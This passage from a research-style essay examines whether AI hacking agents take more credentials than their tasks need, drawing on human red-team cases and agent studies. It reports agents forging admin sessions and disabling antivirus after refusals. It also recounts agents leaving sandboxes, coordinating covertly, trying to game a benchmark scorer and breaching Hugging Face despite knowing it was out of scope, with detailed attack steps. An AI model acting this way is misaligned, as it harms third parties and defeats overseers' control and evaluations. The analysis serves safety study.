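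Then the trusted agents set new targets, including the workstations that administrators use. One of the accounts the team had already copied administered the servers that manage most of the Windows machines, and the team reached the workstations through those servers. The team had not needed that credential for its early targets, but it did need it for this later one. Collecting it early helped because the trusted agents gave the team more work in the same network.

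The team also made some careful choices. It found one certificate while searching everybody's files in the file store, but it had a specific reason to take it. The certificate's name suggested that it belonged to a server that was useful for attacking the domain.

Near the end, the team accessed a screen that operators use to monitor industrial equipment but went no further. CISA says this was because little time remained, so it is poor evidence of restraint. Although the team controlled the domain, it never found a path to the separate network that holds the industrial devices.

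### When the trophy is the assignment

CISA's July 2024 advisory describes a test of a federal agency in which the team was assigned to compromise the domain and identify routes into other networks. The task required domain administrator rights, so those rights were not surplus.

The team found several of its most useful credentials in one password file that a former employee had left on an open file share. The file listed several privileged service accounts, including a domain administrator in the agency's parent domain. Later the team took over a domain administrator's session and copied the credentials of the entire domain.

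The team selected several backup accounts for each role, such as server administrator or workstation administrator, in case defenders locked or disabled the one it was using. If the main account never fails, the backups count as surplus in hindsight. But they are a sensible precaution, and they add little to the team's reach because a second server administrator account often gives access to the same servers as the first.

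Some of the team's other actions are harder to tie to its goal. While searching the agency's servers for credentials and other sensitive information, it obtained personal data. It also went beyond identifying routes to other networks. It used a credential from one partner organisation to find a weak administrator account at a second, cracked the password and moved onto one of the second partner's machines. This proved that the route worked, which an assessor might well consider part of the job. The team left the system logs intact so that defenders could trace everything it had done.

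The three assessments support the case for objective-led tests. Control of the domain wasn't always enough to reach the target, and one route reached it without that control.

| Target | Role of domain-wide control | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Two specialised servers, 2022 test | The team had it and used it | Not reached |
| Six sensitive Linux systems, November 2024 advisory | The route didn't need it | Reached |
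| Administrators' workstations, November 2024 advisory | The team used an account copied from the domain | Reached |
| Industrial device network, November 2024 advisory | The team had it | Not reached |
| A federal agency's domain, July 2024 advisory | It was the target | Reached |

### What the professional rules require

Hired testers, unlike criminals, work under rules, most of which cover where they may go and what happens to the data afterwards. NIST's *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (2008) calls for a written plan before any test, which should list the systems that testers may and may not examine. One example of an excluded system is a payroll database that the organisation considers too important to risk. If part of the network belongs to someone else, that owner usually has to consent in writing too.

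Some testing tools need domain administrator rights. For these, NIST advises the organisation to create a new administrator account for each tester and to disable or delete the accounts when the test ends. This is much less disruptive than letting testers use a stolen account, because the organisation can close a temporary account without locking out an employee. The approach doesn't suit a test of whether an intruder could steal administrator rights.

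NIST also makes outside testers responsible for protecting everything they collect when they handle, store and delete it. TIBER-EU similarly requires a test plan that sets out which techniques the team may and may not use and how it will protect people's privacy. The team must explain how it will log all its actions and delete the firm's sensitive material from its own machines once it has delivered its final documents. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Red Team Test Report Guidance* (2025) requires the team's report to cover all the attack actions it performed.

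CISA's teams followed some comparable practices. In the November 2024 case, the team encrypted the data it moved and kept its stored data behind a private network that required multifactor authentication.

A stolen password still works after the red team deletes its copy, so the tested organisation has to change it. In the 2022 assessment, the password behind the domain's signing key had not changed for over a decade, and CISA warns that a copy of such a key could let an intruder back in years later. The organisation has to change that password twice before old copies become useless. Leftover tools are also a risk. In the November 2024 case, the red team got in through a backdoor that an earlier tester had failed to remove.

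The ECB's guidance on test plans does not require a team to take as few credentials as possible, but it does weaken one motive for hoarding them. If a team gets stuck, the firm can give it a "leg-up", such as access to a system or some inside information, so that the test can move on to the next flag. Because testers can ask for this help, they have less need to keep spare passwords, whereas an intrusion agent in a real network normally has nobody to ask.

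### Volt Typhoon and access for later

The best official record of speculative collection by an unsanctioned group is *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure* (2024), which CISA wrote with the National Security Agency, the FBI and other agencies in the United States and four allied countries. It describes Volt Typhoon, a group the agencies attribute to the Chinese state. The group had broken into the office networks of American communications, energy, transport and water organisations, and had kept access to some of them for at least five years.

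The group repeatedly copies a domain's entire credential database, a file on the domain controller that contains every account's username, scrambled password and group memberships. It probably took the file from three domain controllers at one victim over four years, and it took another victim's file twice in nine months. After getting legitimate accounts, the group did very little except look around.

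According to CISA, the group reached the domain controller using an account that already had domain administrator rights. The copy gave them other accounts to use if they lost that one, but it didn't increase what they could reach inside the domain that day.

If half of all accounts change their password each year, independently of one another, a stolen password has a one in eight chance of still working after three years. An intruder who copied a thousand passwords and could crack them all would then expect about 125 to work. Returning for a fresh copy would raise that number and add accounts created since the last visit. An intruder who plans to finish the same day gains almost nothing from the extra passwords or from a later copy.

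The agencies assess with high confidence that the group is positioning itself to disrupt physical infrastructure in a future crisis or conflict, which fits this long horizon. At one water utility, the intruders spent nine months moving through the network and reached a server holding saved connections to water treatment plants, wells and an electrical substation. In another case, they entered one control system and were in a position to enter a second.

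Microsoft reached a similar but more cautious view, judging with moderate confidence that the campaign was developing the ability to disrupt communications between the United States and Asia during a future crisis. It described the group as typically focused on espionage, whereas the agencies think the group's choice of targets and behaviour don't fit ordinary espionage.

Using this purpose to explain the hoarding is somewhat circular, because the agencies inferred the purpose partly from the group taking credentials and then doing little with them. They also have other evidence, such as one case in which the group collected diagrams and documents about industrial equipment, which would be useful for physical disruption. How much of what the group took was surplus depends on its orders, which no outsider has seen. The credential database was almost all surplus if the task was to read one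 file, but close to the centre of what the group needed if the task was to be able to get back in during a war.

### Who gains from extra access

A tester, a criminal who resells access and a spy can all finish with a very large haul, but their incentives are different.

The tester is paid to show what could go wrong, and a broader compromise makes the report more persuasive. Getting caught has few consequences for the tester. In the November 2024 assessment, defenders spent several weeks removing the team's access, until it remained on only four machines. Eventually the team and the trusted agents agreed that the defenders would stand down and watch so that the test could continue. A criminal would not get that help. The main constraints on the tester are the end date and whatever the client has put off limits.

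A criminal who resells access doesn't yet know what the buyer will want. One buyer may want customer data and another a company to extort, so broad access should appeal to more of them. Administrator rights are especially attractive to sell for the same reason that they make a good trophy. Collecting access is the reseller's objective, so hardly any of it counts as surplus. The reseller also has less reason than a spy to care whether the access lasts for years, as long as it works when the buyer tries it.

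A spy loses far more from detection, because one alarm could undo years of work. This risk makes a few large thefts followed by long periods of inactivity more attractive than frequent use of what was stolen, though it doesn't necessarily make the spy collect less. Volt Typhoon broadly fits this pattern. CISA reports that in some cases its members may even have avoided using stolen credentials outside normal working hours so as not to trigger an alert.

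So collecting many credentials and privileges wouldn't by itself distinguish an agent from a person. An agent assigned only to fetch a payroll file doesn't need to impress a client, sell what it takes or prepare for a war. If it collects as widely as human red teams and intruders do, it may be copying their behavior without sharing their reasons.

### The missing human rate

We can't use these cases to estimate how often people take more than they need. CISA publishes an assessment when it has lessons for other organisations, and a team that took over a domain unnoticed offers more lessons than one that gave up without getting in. Known intrusions are also a skewed sample, because an intruder who took a single password and left is less likely to be detected. Volt Typhoon deletes logs selectively, so even the evidence from a known intrusion may understate what the group took.

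The published accounts also leave out the numbers needed to calculate a surplus. In the November 2024 assessment, the team took 61 private keys, but we don't know how many it used. The surplus in hindsight would be 92% if it used five and 51% if it used thirty. CISA says only that the team copied "several" administrator accounts from the domain controller.

Better records probably exist. A&O Shearman's *ECB publishes TIBER-EU SSM implementation guide under DORA* (2025), a law firm's note, explains that the European Union's significant banks must undergo threat-led tests at least every three years. These tests have agreed flags, and their reports must cover every attack action, so a researcher with access to the reports could compare what each team took with what its flag required. Banks have a reason to keep the reports private, because each one explains how to break into a bank. The human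 rate of surplus access will remain unknown until someone makes that comparison.

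## Controlled tests of intrusion agents

In a controlled test, researchers can fix the objective, repeat the run and log everything the agent takes. Published cases of human intruders lack these features. Several groups have tested agents this way since 2025, mostly to measure their capability, and some gave credit for every account or machine an agent took over. Readers therefore have to work out from what the researchers recorded how much access an agent took beyond what its task needed.

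### Getting past a refusal

Irregular, a security company that works with leading AI developers to measure their models' hacking ability, published the experiments in *Emergent Cyber Behavior* in March 2026. It built a network for a fictional company, MegaCorp, and gave AI agents routine office jobs there, so they didn't start out as intrusion agents.

In the first experiment, a user asked when the chief executive would step down and who would take over. The answer was in an unpublished shareholders' report on the company's internal wiki. A lead agent passed the request to an analyst agent, which had an ordinary wiki account and internet access and could run code. The analyst tried to open the report but was denied access because only administrators could view it. It reported the restriction, and the lead agent told it to try again. The analyst then read the wiki software's source code, found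 the secret key that the wiki used to sign login sessions, forged an administrator's session and fetched the report.

On its summary page, Irregular describes this agent as "told only to retrieve a document". The full prompts are much pushier, with instructions for the lead agent to be ruthless about requirements and to have its analysts "creatively work around any obstacles", and the line "Do not take no for an answer!" Nothing in the prompts mentioned hacking, but a lead agent that accepted the refusal would have been disobeying them. Irregular argues that developers often write prompts like these because they help agents finish tasks. If so, the result is relevant to many companies, but it applies to an agent under pressure to succeed, which may behave quite differently from one simply asked for a document.

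By the definition of task need, the forged session probably wasn't surplus access, because only administrators could open the report and the agent needed administrator rights to get it without asking anyone. The agent still broke the company's rules and gained far more reach than one report required, since anyone with the signing key could also forge other users' sessions. In the log that Irregular prints, the agent used the forged session only to fetch the report.

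The second experiment comes closer to showing an agent taking more access than its task needs. An agent that ran a backup server was told in its prompt that downloads were urgent and that it shouldn't accept errors "for any reason". A user, playing an attacker who had got into the company's chat system, asked it to download a file that was actually malware. Antivirus software blocked the download. The agent tried to switch the antivirus off but lacked permission, so it opened a script in its tools folder that was unrelated to downloads. The script contained an administrator's password, which the agent used to switch off the antivirus and finish the download.

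The agent had no specific reason to expect a password in that script, so opening it was speculative. But it took only one credential, after its narrower attempts had failed, and used it at once. This looks more like a reaction to a setback than like stocking up for later. (In the third experiment, two agents smuggled a password past a filter and into a social media post. They already had the password in the document they were working from, so the experiment concerns disclosure rather than collection.)

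Irregular doesn't give the number of runs or name the models. On its summary page, it reports offensive behaviour in "a meaningful fraction of runs". According to the full report, the backup agent was likely to stop once the antivirus had blocked the file, and the agents in the third experiment refused in most runs. Irregular proposes four causes of the offensive behaviour: the freedom to run any code, urgent prompts, obstacles that invite a workaround, and agents that keep urging each other on. The report includes no comparison with calmer prompts, so we can't tell how much the urgency mattered.

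Irregular also has a commercial interest in the result, because companies that worry about their own agents are more likely to pay for security testing. The printed logs are still good evidence that agents can behave this way, but they don't show how often they do.

### Every account counts as a success

In *Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?*, Happe and Cito (2025) tested agents that were meant to break in. They used a public practice network with five Windows servers in three domains and software that imitates employees at work. In each of six two-hour runs, an agent started on a machine inside the network. One OpenAI model, o1, planned the attack, and another, GPT-4o, chose and ran the commands.

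The prompt told the agent to "gather as many active directory accounts" as possible, get into the network's computers, and ultimately take control of the domain. The agent took over one to three accounts per run, 1.8 on average, and five different accounts across all six runs. An account counted only if the agent had its readable password or had successfully logged in with a stolen substitute for the password, such as a ticket. Both models are now old, and newer ones would probably get further. Happe and Cito also calculate an average cost of $17.47 per account, treating each account as a unit of output.

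Under this assignment, the task need *N* includes every account the agent can get, so *A* ∖ *N* contains no accounts, however many the agent takes. Professional testers sorted the agent's work by ATT&CK technique, and 102 of the 209 tasks under the ten most common techniques were attempts to get credentials. The prompt called for such attempts, so this count doesn't show that the agent sought more credentials than its task needed. Another prompt told the model running the commands to report findings that weren't directly related to its current task. This is sensible in a penetration test, but it means the agent also had instructions to keep incidental credentials.

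Making domain control the goal causes a similar problem. Suppose one agent would seek domain control in any network, and another would seek it only when asked. If the prompt asks for it, both might try in 95% of runs, so an attempt is no evidence of which kind of agent is being tested. More runs with the same prompt wouldn't distinguish them either. Training in a simulator like CyberBattleSim has the same limitation when the assigned goal is to take over every machine.

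To tell the two agents apart, a researcher could keep the same practice network but ask for one file on one server. If the agent got the file with an ordinary account and then pursued the domain administrator's account, the test would show it seeking access that its task didn't require.

Happe and Cito recorded something close to unused access. The testers who reviewed the logs counted an average of 6.5 "leads" at the end of a run, which were openings the agent had noted but hadn't followed up. Some leads were stolen tickets or scrambled passwords, but others were writable file shares and software flaws, so the figure isn't a count of unused credentials.

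Happe and Cito (2026), in a replication report on the same paper, describe five model set-ups with six runs each, again scored by accounts compromised. They have released the logs, which contain the commands and their output. Someone could use the logs to separate the credentials that the agents used in those thirty runs from those they never tried. It would be harder to tell which credentials a narrower task would have needed, because no run had a narrower task.

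### One database or forty-eight

In *Incalmo*, Singer, Lucas and colleagues (2025) gave agents more specific targets. They built 40 simulated networks, each with 22 to 50 machines. The goal was to steal key data files in ten of the networks and to gain full control of key machines in the other thirty. In their system, also called Incalmo, a language model plans the attack in broad steps, such as scanning a network or moving to another machine, and conventional software carries out each step. With Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 as the planner, Incalmo reached at least one target in 37 of the 40 networks. The best earlier system they tried, in which the same model wrote its own commands, did so in 3.

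One network is modelled on the 2017 breach of Equifax, an American credit bureau, and has 48 databases. In one run, Incalmo broke into a web server, found stored login details there, and used them to enter and copy all 48 databases. Whether this was excessive depends on which of two scores we use. *Success* requires obtaining at least one target in at least one of five trials, so 47 of the 48 databases (98%) were surplus. *TotalAcquisition* is the share of all targets that the system obtains across its trials, so no database was surplus under that score.

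Whether an agent took more than it needed depends on its instructions. One example Singer and colleagues give of a goal in the prompt is to try to exfiltrate data from a network. An agent with that goal could reasonably take one database or all of them, so the result is weak evidence of whether it took too much.

Sometimes the planner did stop after one target. Incalmo keeps a map of possible attacks that would have shown other available routes, but in many trials the planner didn't check it. Singer and colleagues list this as a limitation and suggest further training to improve coverage. It is one of the more encouraging results on surplus access, because an intrusion agent reached one of its targets and stopped. This isn't clear evidence of restraint, since the planner may have misjudged the task as complete or been unable to use the map. But training it to continue would raise its score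 and might also remove a useful tendency to stop.

A high number of break-ins doesn't necessarily mean that an agent is seeking more access. With Claude Haiku 3.5, a smaller model, as the planner, Incalmo infected all fifteen public web servers in one network twice, which wasted 35 minutes. The second round gave it little or no new reach, so the planner had more likely lost track of what it had already done.

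Incalmo's designers also chose some of what it collects. When the planner requests information from a machine, the software searches common folders for both important data and credentials. None of the five standard tasks is a search for data alone, so any extra passwords the software finds are weak evidence about the model's tendencies.

Singer and colleagues came closest to measuring surplus when they studied why the earlier system failed. They wrote a reference solution for each test network in that analysis and counted a task as relevant only if a successful attack required it. Between 47% and 90% of the system's tasks were irrelevant, depending on the model and the network. The irrelevant tasks included guessing passwords and looking for badly configured files.

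This applies the hindsight standard to actions instead of access, and it includes failed attempts. But it shows that researchers who build a network can write down what the objective requires before the agent starts. In a real network, that is the difficult part of measuring surplus.

### Agents and professionals on a live network

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) describes a Stanford-led test on a real university network with about 8,000 machines. The researchers recruited ten professionals and compared them with several AI agents, including their own system, ARTEMIS, in which a supervising model assigns work to other models. Each professional received an account with a student's permissions. The researchers compared up to ten hours of each professional's work with the first ten hours of each ARTEMIS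 run.

The assignment was to find weaknesses, as in an ordinary penetration test, with no particular file to reach. The score for each valid weakness combined its technical difficulty with its severity. For a weakness that the tester exploited, the score was

detection difficulty + exploitation difficulty + severity

If a participant only confirmed that the conditions for a weakness were present, the scorers subtracted a fifth of the exploitation difficulty instead of adding all of it. For example, a server controller that still accepted its factory password had a difficulty of 3 on both scales and a severity of 8. Exploiting it scored 14 points, and only confirming it would have scored 10.4. Participants therefore earned more points for getting in, but copying another fifty passwords afterwards earned nothing extra unless those passwords revealed another weakness.

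The better of two ARTEMIS configurations came second overall, and nine of its eleven submitted findings were valid. Lin and colleagues saw professionals use passwords they had found to gain higher privileges, and copy stored credentials from Windows machines. Several professionals also tried to intercept other people's logins. ARTEMIS tended to report a weakness immediately and move on, while the best professionals were more likely to use a foothold to gain further access.

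This suggests that ARTEMIS may have taken less follow-on access than the best human testers. We'd expect the opposite from an agent with a strong tendency to collect access. But Lin and colleagues didn't publish a count of credentials, and the agent's job was to submit findings. Its haste also hurt its results. On one type of device, it reported minor faults but missed what 80% of the professionals found, a way to take control of Windows machines.

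The program around a model can also affect its behavior. Claude Code and another agent system, MAPTA, refused the assignment. ARTEMIS didn't, even though its two configurations used the same underlying models as those systems. Lin and colleagues attribute the difference to the surrounding program and its prompts. If these can determine whether a model attacks at all, they could plausibly also affect how many passwords it takes, so a surplus measured with one program may not hold for another.

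ARTEMIS also claimed to have logged in with default passwords when the server had sent it back to the login page. A researcher who counted credentials from the agent's notes would therefore overstate the access it gained.

No person or agent left the approved parts of the network. A researcher watched each agent throughout and could stop it, and ARTEMIS wrote prompts for its sub-agents that were partly meant to keep them in bounds. Staying in bounds is weak evidence about whether the agents took more credentials than they needed, because the approved area was so large that an agent could have collected many unneeded credentials without leaving it. Detection was also less of a threat than usual, because the university's IT staff knew about the test and approved actions they would otherwise have blocked.

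The study recorded the professionals' screens and commands, which provide some of the data needed to estimate how often people take more access than they need. Lin and colleagues plan to delete the recordings after a retention period. Anyone using the recordings would still have to decide what access each finding required, because the participants had no single objective.

### Leaving scope is a different measurement

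The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, has a cyber range called "The Last Ones", which simulates a 32-step attack. Counting the steps an agent completes measures its skill more finely than recording only whether it finished, but doesn't measure which credentials or privileges it took beyond those the steps required. If one step is to take over a powerful account, the agent gets credit for doing so, as in the practice network.

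A test could come closer to showing what a model does unasked by recording how often it attacks machines it was told not to attack. For example, one model might do this in 30% of runs and another in 5%.

The difference would be large, and it would concern behaviour that was not part of the assignment. But it wouldn't tell us how much surplus access either model collected. Scope depends on which systems the agent may touch, and surplus on what access its task needs, so an agent sent for a payroll file could exceed either limit without exceeding the other:

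| What the agent does | Leaves scope? | Takes surplus access? |
|---|---|---|
| Uses three needed credentials on permitted machines | No | No |
| Also empties a password store on a permitted machine | No | Yes |
| Goes through a supplier's machine because there is no other route | Yes | No |
| Gets the file, then breaks into a supplier | Yes | Yes |

An out-of-scope attack could belong in either of the last two rows. It is surplus if a narrower route was available or if the agent already had what it needed, and we can't determine either from the percentage alone. The percentage also doesn't measure surplus in runs without such an attack, and in some of those the agent may have taken every password on the permitted machines.

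### The missing experiment

Each existing test has only part of what we need to answer this question. Yang and colleagues and *FORTIS* used tasks with known access needs but didn't test break-ins. The intrusion tests involve breaking in and finding credentials, but they either reward wide access or set objectives too open-ended to determine how much access is needed.

A better experiment would use the same small objective in every run, such as fetching one payroll file that an agent can reach with three ordinary credentials. The network would also contain credentials the agent doesn't need. One unneeded password could be in the same settings file as a needed one, so that the agent can't avoid reading it. Sixty more could be in a separate password store, away from the shortest path to the file. The prompt would ask for the file without mentioning credentials or telling the agent to overcome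 obstacles, and the score would depend only on getting the file.

The test would first vary whether the agent knows the short path. In half the runs, the prompt would describe the path and say that there is no shorter one. Without that assurance, the agent might sensibly open the password store to look for a shortcut. Singer and colleagues have already varied what an agent knows in a similar way. They compared versions of Incalmo in which the planner could or couldn't use the system's records of the network and map of possible attacks. With them, the planner succeeded in one to five more of the ten networks, depending on the model. The researchers didn't compare how much surplus access the planner took.

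The second variable is the penalty for detection. In half the runs, opening the password store would have no consequences. In the other half, the prompt would warn the agent that a simulated defender might notice and throw it out, in which case it would lose 200 steps.

The researchers would have to set that risk high enough to make opening the store a bad choice. Suppose, as in the earlier calculation, that opening the store takes one step and saves an average of 38 steps for an agent that is still searching. If detection counts as 200 steps, a 2% chance of it brings the expected total for opening the store to only 5 steps. A sensible agent would therefore open it anyway, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the agent ignores detection. Leaving the store alone becomes the better choice only when the risk is above 18.5%. At 30%, the expected total is 1 + 0.3 × 200 = 61 steps.

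| | Detection has no cost | 30% chance of losing 200 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Short path hidden | Saves 38, costs 1: open the store | Saves 38, costs 61: leave it |
| Short path known | Saves 0, costs 1: leave it | Saves 0, costs 61: leave it |

An agent that only searches sensibly would open the store in only one of the four conditions. An agent that generally seeks access and has aims beyond this task might also open it when the path is known and detection carries no penalty. An agent with a trained habit might open it in all four. The condition with a known path and no penalty for detection is the most informative, because even a weak preference for extra access could show up there.

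The log should put each credential into one of three groups. *Needed* credentials are on the short path, *tried* ones are others the agent attempted to use, and *unused* ones are those it took but never tried. Suppose an agent takes the three needed credentials, the extra password in the settings file and all sixty from the store, but tries only two of the sixty. The log would show 3 needed, 2 tried and 59 unused. The password from the settings file is one of the 59, but the agent took it incidentally, so the log should mark it separately.

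The researchers should record when the agent took each credential and test for themselves that it works, since ARTEMIS sometimes reported failed logins as successful. If several paths through the network require equally few credentials, they should compare what the agent took with what each path requires. The run should continue for a fixed time after the agent delivers the file, because any credentials it takes then can't be part of the search for it.

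This would require more runs than most of these studies used. If an agent overreaches in none of *n* independent runs, the 95% upper limit on its true rate of overreach is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). That limit is 39% for six runs, the number Happe and Cito used, and 3% for a hundred.

A hundred runs in each of the four conditions would make 400 runs per model. An Incalmo trial lasted at most 75 minutes and cost up to about $15, so testing one model at that price would take up to 500 hours and cost up to about $6,000. Researchers could spread the runs across several copies of the network. Newer models may cost more, but the expense seems manageable for a well-funded lab. Repeating the runs with prompts as urgent as Irregular's would also show whether urgency makes an agent collect more access or only makes it less likely to accept a refusal.

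## OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face in July 2026

Nobody has run that experiment, but an accident in July 2026 produced some of the same evidence on a much larger scale. While OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, hundreds of its agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The agents had a written assignment and left records of their commands, their messages to each other and their reasoning, a combination of evidence that no human intruder provides.

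There are three main accounts of the incident. OpenAI published a technical report. Hugging Face published a timeline on 27 July, and *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes it at length. OpenAI also let three outside researchers spend six days on its premises studying the agents' behaviour, and *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports their findings. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

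### A benchmark with impossible tasks

The test used ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks. In each task, an agent has to exploit a known weakness in a program to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. Agents were told to use only that weakness and warned that any other method would fail. OpenAI ran the agents in sandboxes, isolated environments that should have had no internet access. To measure the models' full ability, it turned off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking.

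Many of the tasks were impossible. According to Wijk and colleagues, the benchmark's developers estimate that the specified weakness doesn't allow a break-in for about 30–40% of the programs. OpenAI found that no model had ever answered 198 of the tasks correctly, or 22%. (These figures don't quite fit, because 30% would be about 270 tasks. Some of the answers that OpenAI counted as correct may have used a different weakness.)

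The agents were supposed to work separately, but they all downloaded software from Artifactory, a package store inside OpenAI's network. Some discovered they could leave each other messages there. Between 8 and 13 July, roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on this improvised message board. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face. Of the tasks agents discussed there, 93% were among the 198 that no model had solved.

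Within hours, agents on the board had worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags, so they could calculate the right flag for any task. But because of what they read in the benchmark's paper, they expected the scorer to check their transcripts and reject any flag they hadn't obtained through the specified weakness. OpenAI hadn't set up such a check, so according to Wijk and colleagues, the agents could have passed by submitting the calculated flags.

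### What the agents needed from Hugging Face

Whether the agents took surplus access depends on which objective we give them.

| Objective | What it required from Hugging Face |
|---|---|
| Solve the assigned task | Nothing |
| Get a passing score | Nothing, because the calculated flag was enough |
| Satisfy the check that the agents expected | Possibly information about the scorer, or a solution to copy |

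If the objective was to solve the assigned task, everything the agents took from Hugging Face was surplus, because the program each one had to attack was on OpenAI's own systems. (No amount of access would be enough for an impossible task, so there is no *N* to subtract.) If the objective was a passing score, everything was still surplus in hindsight, because the check the agents were trying to get around didn't exist. But an agent that expected the scorer to reject its flag had a reason to look for a way around that check, so given what the agents knew, some of the access was part of that search.

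The instructions ruled out that search. Wijk and colleagues found that agents recognised the attack as out of scope and unethical, and joined anyway. This shows that they broke the rules, but not which credentials were useful to them. The most useful assumption for comparing credentials is that the agents wanted to satisfy the check they expected, because under the other two objectives every credential is surplus.

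### From exposed passwords to administrator rights

On 10 July an agent found the credentials of 14 Hugging Face users in a public dataset. It confirmed that the accounts could upload material and posted the credentials on the message board. One account would probably have been enough to upload a dataset. The agent found the other 13 credentials in the same place, so they were mostly incidental, but it chose to test them and pass them on. The agents also used exposed credentials for other companies' services. SOC Prime's *Hugging Face Breach*, a security vendor's summary, counts four services, two of which the agents inspected but didn't use to get further into Hugging Face.

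The next day, an agent uploaded a dataset designed to make Hugging Face's servers reveal their files. *Every credential was a read* (2026), an analysis of Hugging Face's timeline by the security vendor Delinea, reports that the agent requested three files. One contained the server program's settings and passwords, and the other two contained source code showing how the program processed datasets. The request was narrow, and the files would help the agent get further in.

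Agents eventually ran commands on 41 production "workers", the programs that process datasets. The workers do much the same job, so taking over the forty-first probably added much less access than taking over the first. From one worker, agents obtained root, or full control, of the underlying machine and collected credentials for the Kubernetes cluster. Late on 11 July they reached an access broker, an internal tool that manages access to Hugging Face's clusters, and used its credential to list about 54 Kubernetes destinations. The list showed them where else they could go but did not give them control of those destinations.

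OpenAI says it took under 13 hours to get from the first command on a worker to administrator rights across several clusters. The times in Delinea's analysis agree. An agent read a worker's service-account credential at 10:10 UTC, and the broker's credential gave access to two clusters at 22:43, 12 hours and 33 minutes later. Wijk and colleagues, who had to reconstruct their timestamps, put the first command in the afternoon.

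A faster agent can gain more access that its task doesn't need, because it tries more routes and picks up more credentials on them. In *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, Willison (2026) quotes Hugging Face's conclusion that AI agents let an attacker test many more paths and replace failed ones much faster.

Between 11 and 13 July, agents also took credentials for Hugging Face's VPN (the private network that staff and internal systems use), several public cloud services, its code repositories and its messaging platform. They joined the VPN to get around the network protections that kept outsiders away from the code repositories. It is less clear what the messaging credentials contributed.

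The agents were able to read at least some private data without administrator rights over a cluster. According to OpenAI, one agent used a credential from a dataset worker to read a few rows of a private dataset, and another used a credential from the message board to read ten protected rows of a model-evaluation dataset. We don't know whether the same credentials would have opened the private benchmark files that the agents later copied. If they would have, the agents didn't need administrator rights to copy those files.

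### One read, 136 keys

Intelliway's *An AI agent breached Hugging Face* (2026) reports that at 20:23 UTC on 11 July the agents read a single Kubernetes Secret containing 136 production keys. Delinea quotes Hugging Face as saying that everything that followed that day and the next "descends from it". Two of the keys led to the next steps, one that let the agents join the VPN and one that was the access broker's credential.

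If only those two keys helped, the other 134 (99%) were surplus in hindsight. That figure is an upper limit, because some of the cloud or code credentials the agents used may have come from the same Secret. It also reflects how Hugging Face stored its keys more than how the agents behaved. This was incidental collection, because one read returned the whole Secret and an agent that wanted the VPN key had to take the other 135 too.

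Even an agent that knew little about the Secret's contents would have had a reason to open it. If each key had an independent 1% chance of helping, there was about a 75% chance that at least one would.

The agents' wider reading is better evidence of their tendencies. *hugging face agent intrusion analysis*, the security firm HiddenLayer's study of files that the agents left in public repositories, reports that they went through every Secret in the cluster and every ConfigMap, the Kubernetes object for ordinary settings. They also gained root on the underlying machine in three ways, although the second and third gave them nothing that the first hadn't. The agents used the VPN key within about an hour of reading it and the broker's credential within two and a half hours. This timing suggests that they were searching for keys they could use straight away, although they could have been collecting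 speculatively.

The broker's credential gave the agents much more access than an ordinary key would have. Hugging Face had used one credential for all the clusters behind the broker and given it administrator rights on each. The company acknowledged in its timeline that "we had wrongly provisioned that broker". An agent trying to look inside one cluster therefore got control of several, whether or not it sought that control.

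A count of new identities would also overstate how much access the agents gained with the VPN key. Tailscale (2026), the company that makes the VPN software, reports that the agents copied the key to a series of outside sandboxes and used it to register 181 machines on Hugging Face's network. Every machine received the same permissions, so all but the first added practically no access. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes the attack as running from short-lived sandboxes, so the agents probably had to register again whenever they moved to a new one.

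### Solutions or the scorer?

In the passage Schneier quotes, Hugging Face inferred that the whole break-in was an attempt to steal the test's solutions. OpenAI also says the agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions online. Wijk and colleagues concluded instead that the agents mainly aimed to learn how the scorer worked. The agents hoped to find other ExploitGym runs on Hugging Face that would show them how to fool the scorer.

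Wijk and colleagues have better evidence about motive than Hugging Face does, because they also had the agents' messages and written reasoning. Hugging Face worked only from the agents' commands and its own server logs. Wijk and colleagues point out that many agents were already very confident that their tasks were impossible, so those agents had little reason to look for solutions to steal. But the 700 agents may not all have had the same motive, and some may well have wanted answers.

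| What the agents took | Explained by stealing solutions? | Explained by studying the scorer? |
|---|---|---|
| Users' credentials and control of dataset workers | Yes, as a way in | Yes, as a way in |
| Private files from CyberGym, another security benchmark | Yes | Partly, if they included scoring code or records of runs |
| Administrator rights over clusters | Yes, as a route to private data | Yes, as a route to private data |
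| Hugging Face's private source code | Weakly | Weakly |
| Access to the messaging platform | Weakly | Weakly |

An agent with either motive would seek private material on Hugging Face, so both explain most of the access equally well. Neither explains the access to source code very well, because Hugging Face had no obvious reason to keep ExploitGym's answers in its own code, and OpenAI ran the evaluation on its own systems. An agent might have hoped to find staff discussing the benchmark on the messaging platform, but that is a guess.

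When the agents should have stopped depends on their motive. Early on 12 July, agents copied a 16 MB archive of private CyberGym material, and later that day they downloaded a 731 MB CyberGym file. On 13 July they were still using a stolen key to get into Hugging Face's private code repositories. If they wanted solutions and those files contained them, the agents got into the repositories after reaching their objective, which would be strong evidence of a habit of taking more access than they need.

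But if the agents wanted to know how the scorer checked transcripts, they couldn't have found out at Hugging Face, because no such check existed. Agents searching for something that doesn't exist can keep collecting credentials as long as they search, even if they have no general drive to gain access.

The same ambiguity makes it unclear whether the attack succeeded. OpenAI writes that the agents completed their objectives, but Wijk and colleagues write that by 13 July the agents had never found a general way to fool the scorer. Both statements can be true if the objectives OpenAI means were the benchmark files.

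Activity against Hugging Face fell sharply on 12 July. Wijk and colleagues attribute this partly to the lack of useful results, and we'd expect a rational search to slow down for that reason. But many agents' runs, including those of all the attack's main coordinators, had also ended by that morning, and the researchers don't know why those runs ended.

### How much the agents controlled

Published accounts differ on how far the agents' control extended. In the table below, the figure of 11 machines comes from Intelliway and trackr.live's *Valid Credentials and Overbroad Grants*, which both summarise Hugging Face's timeline. The other entries in that column come from Delinea.

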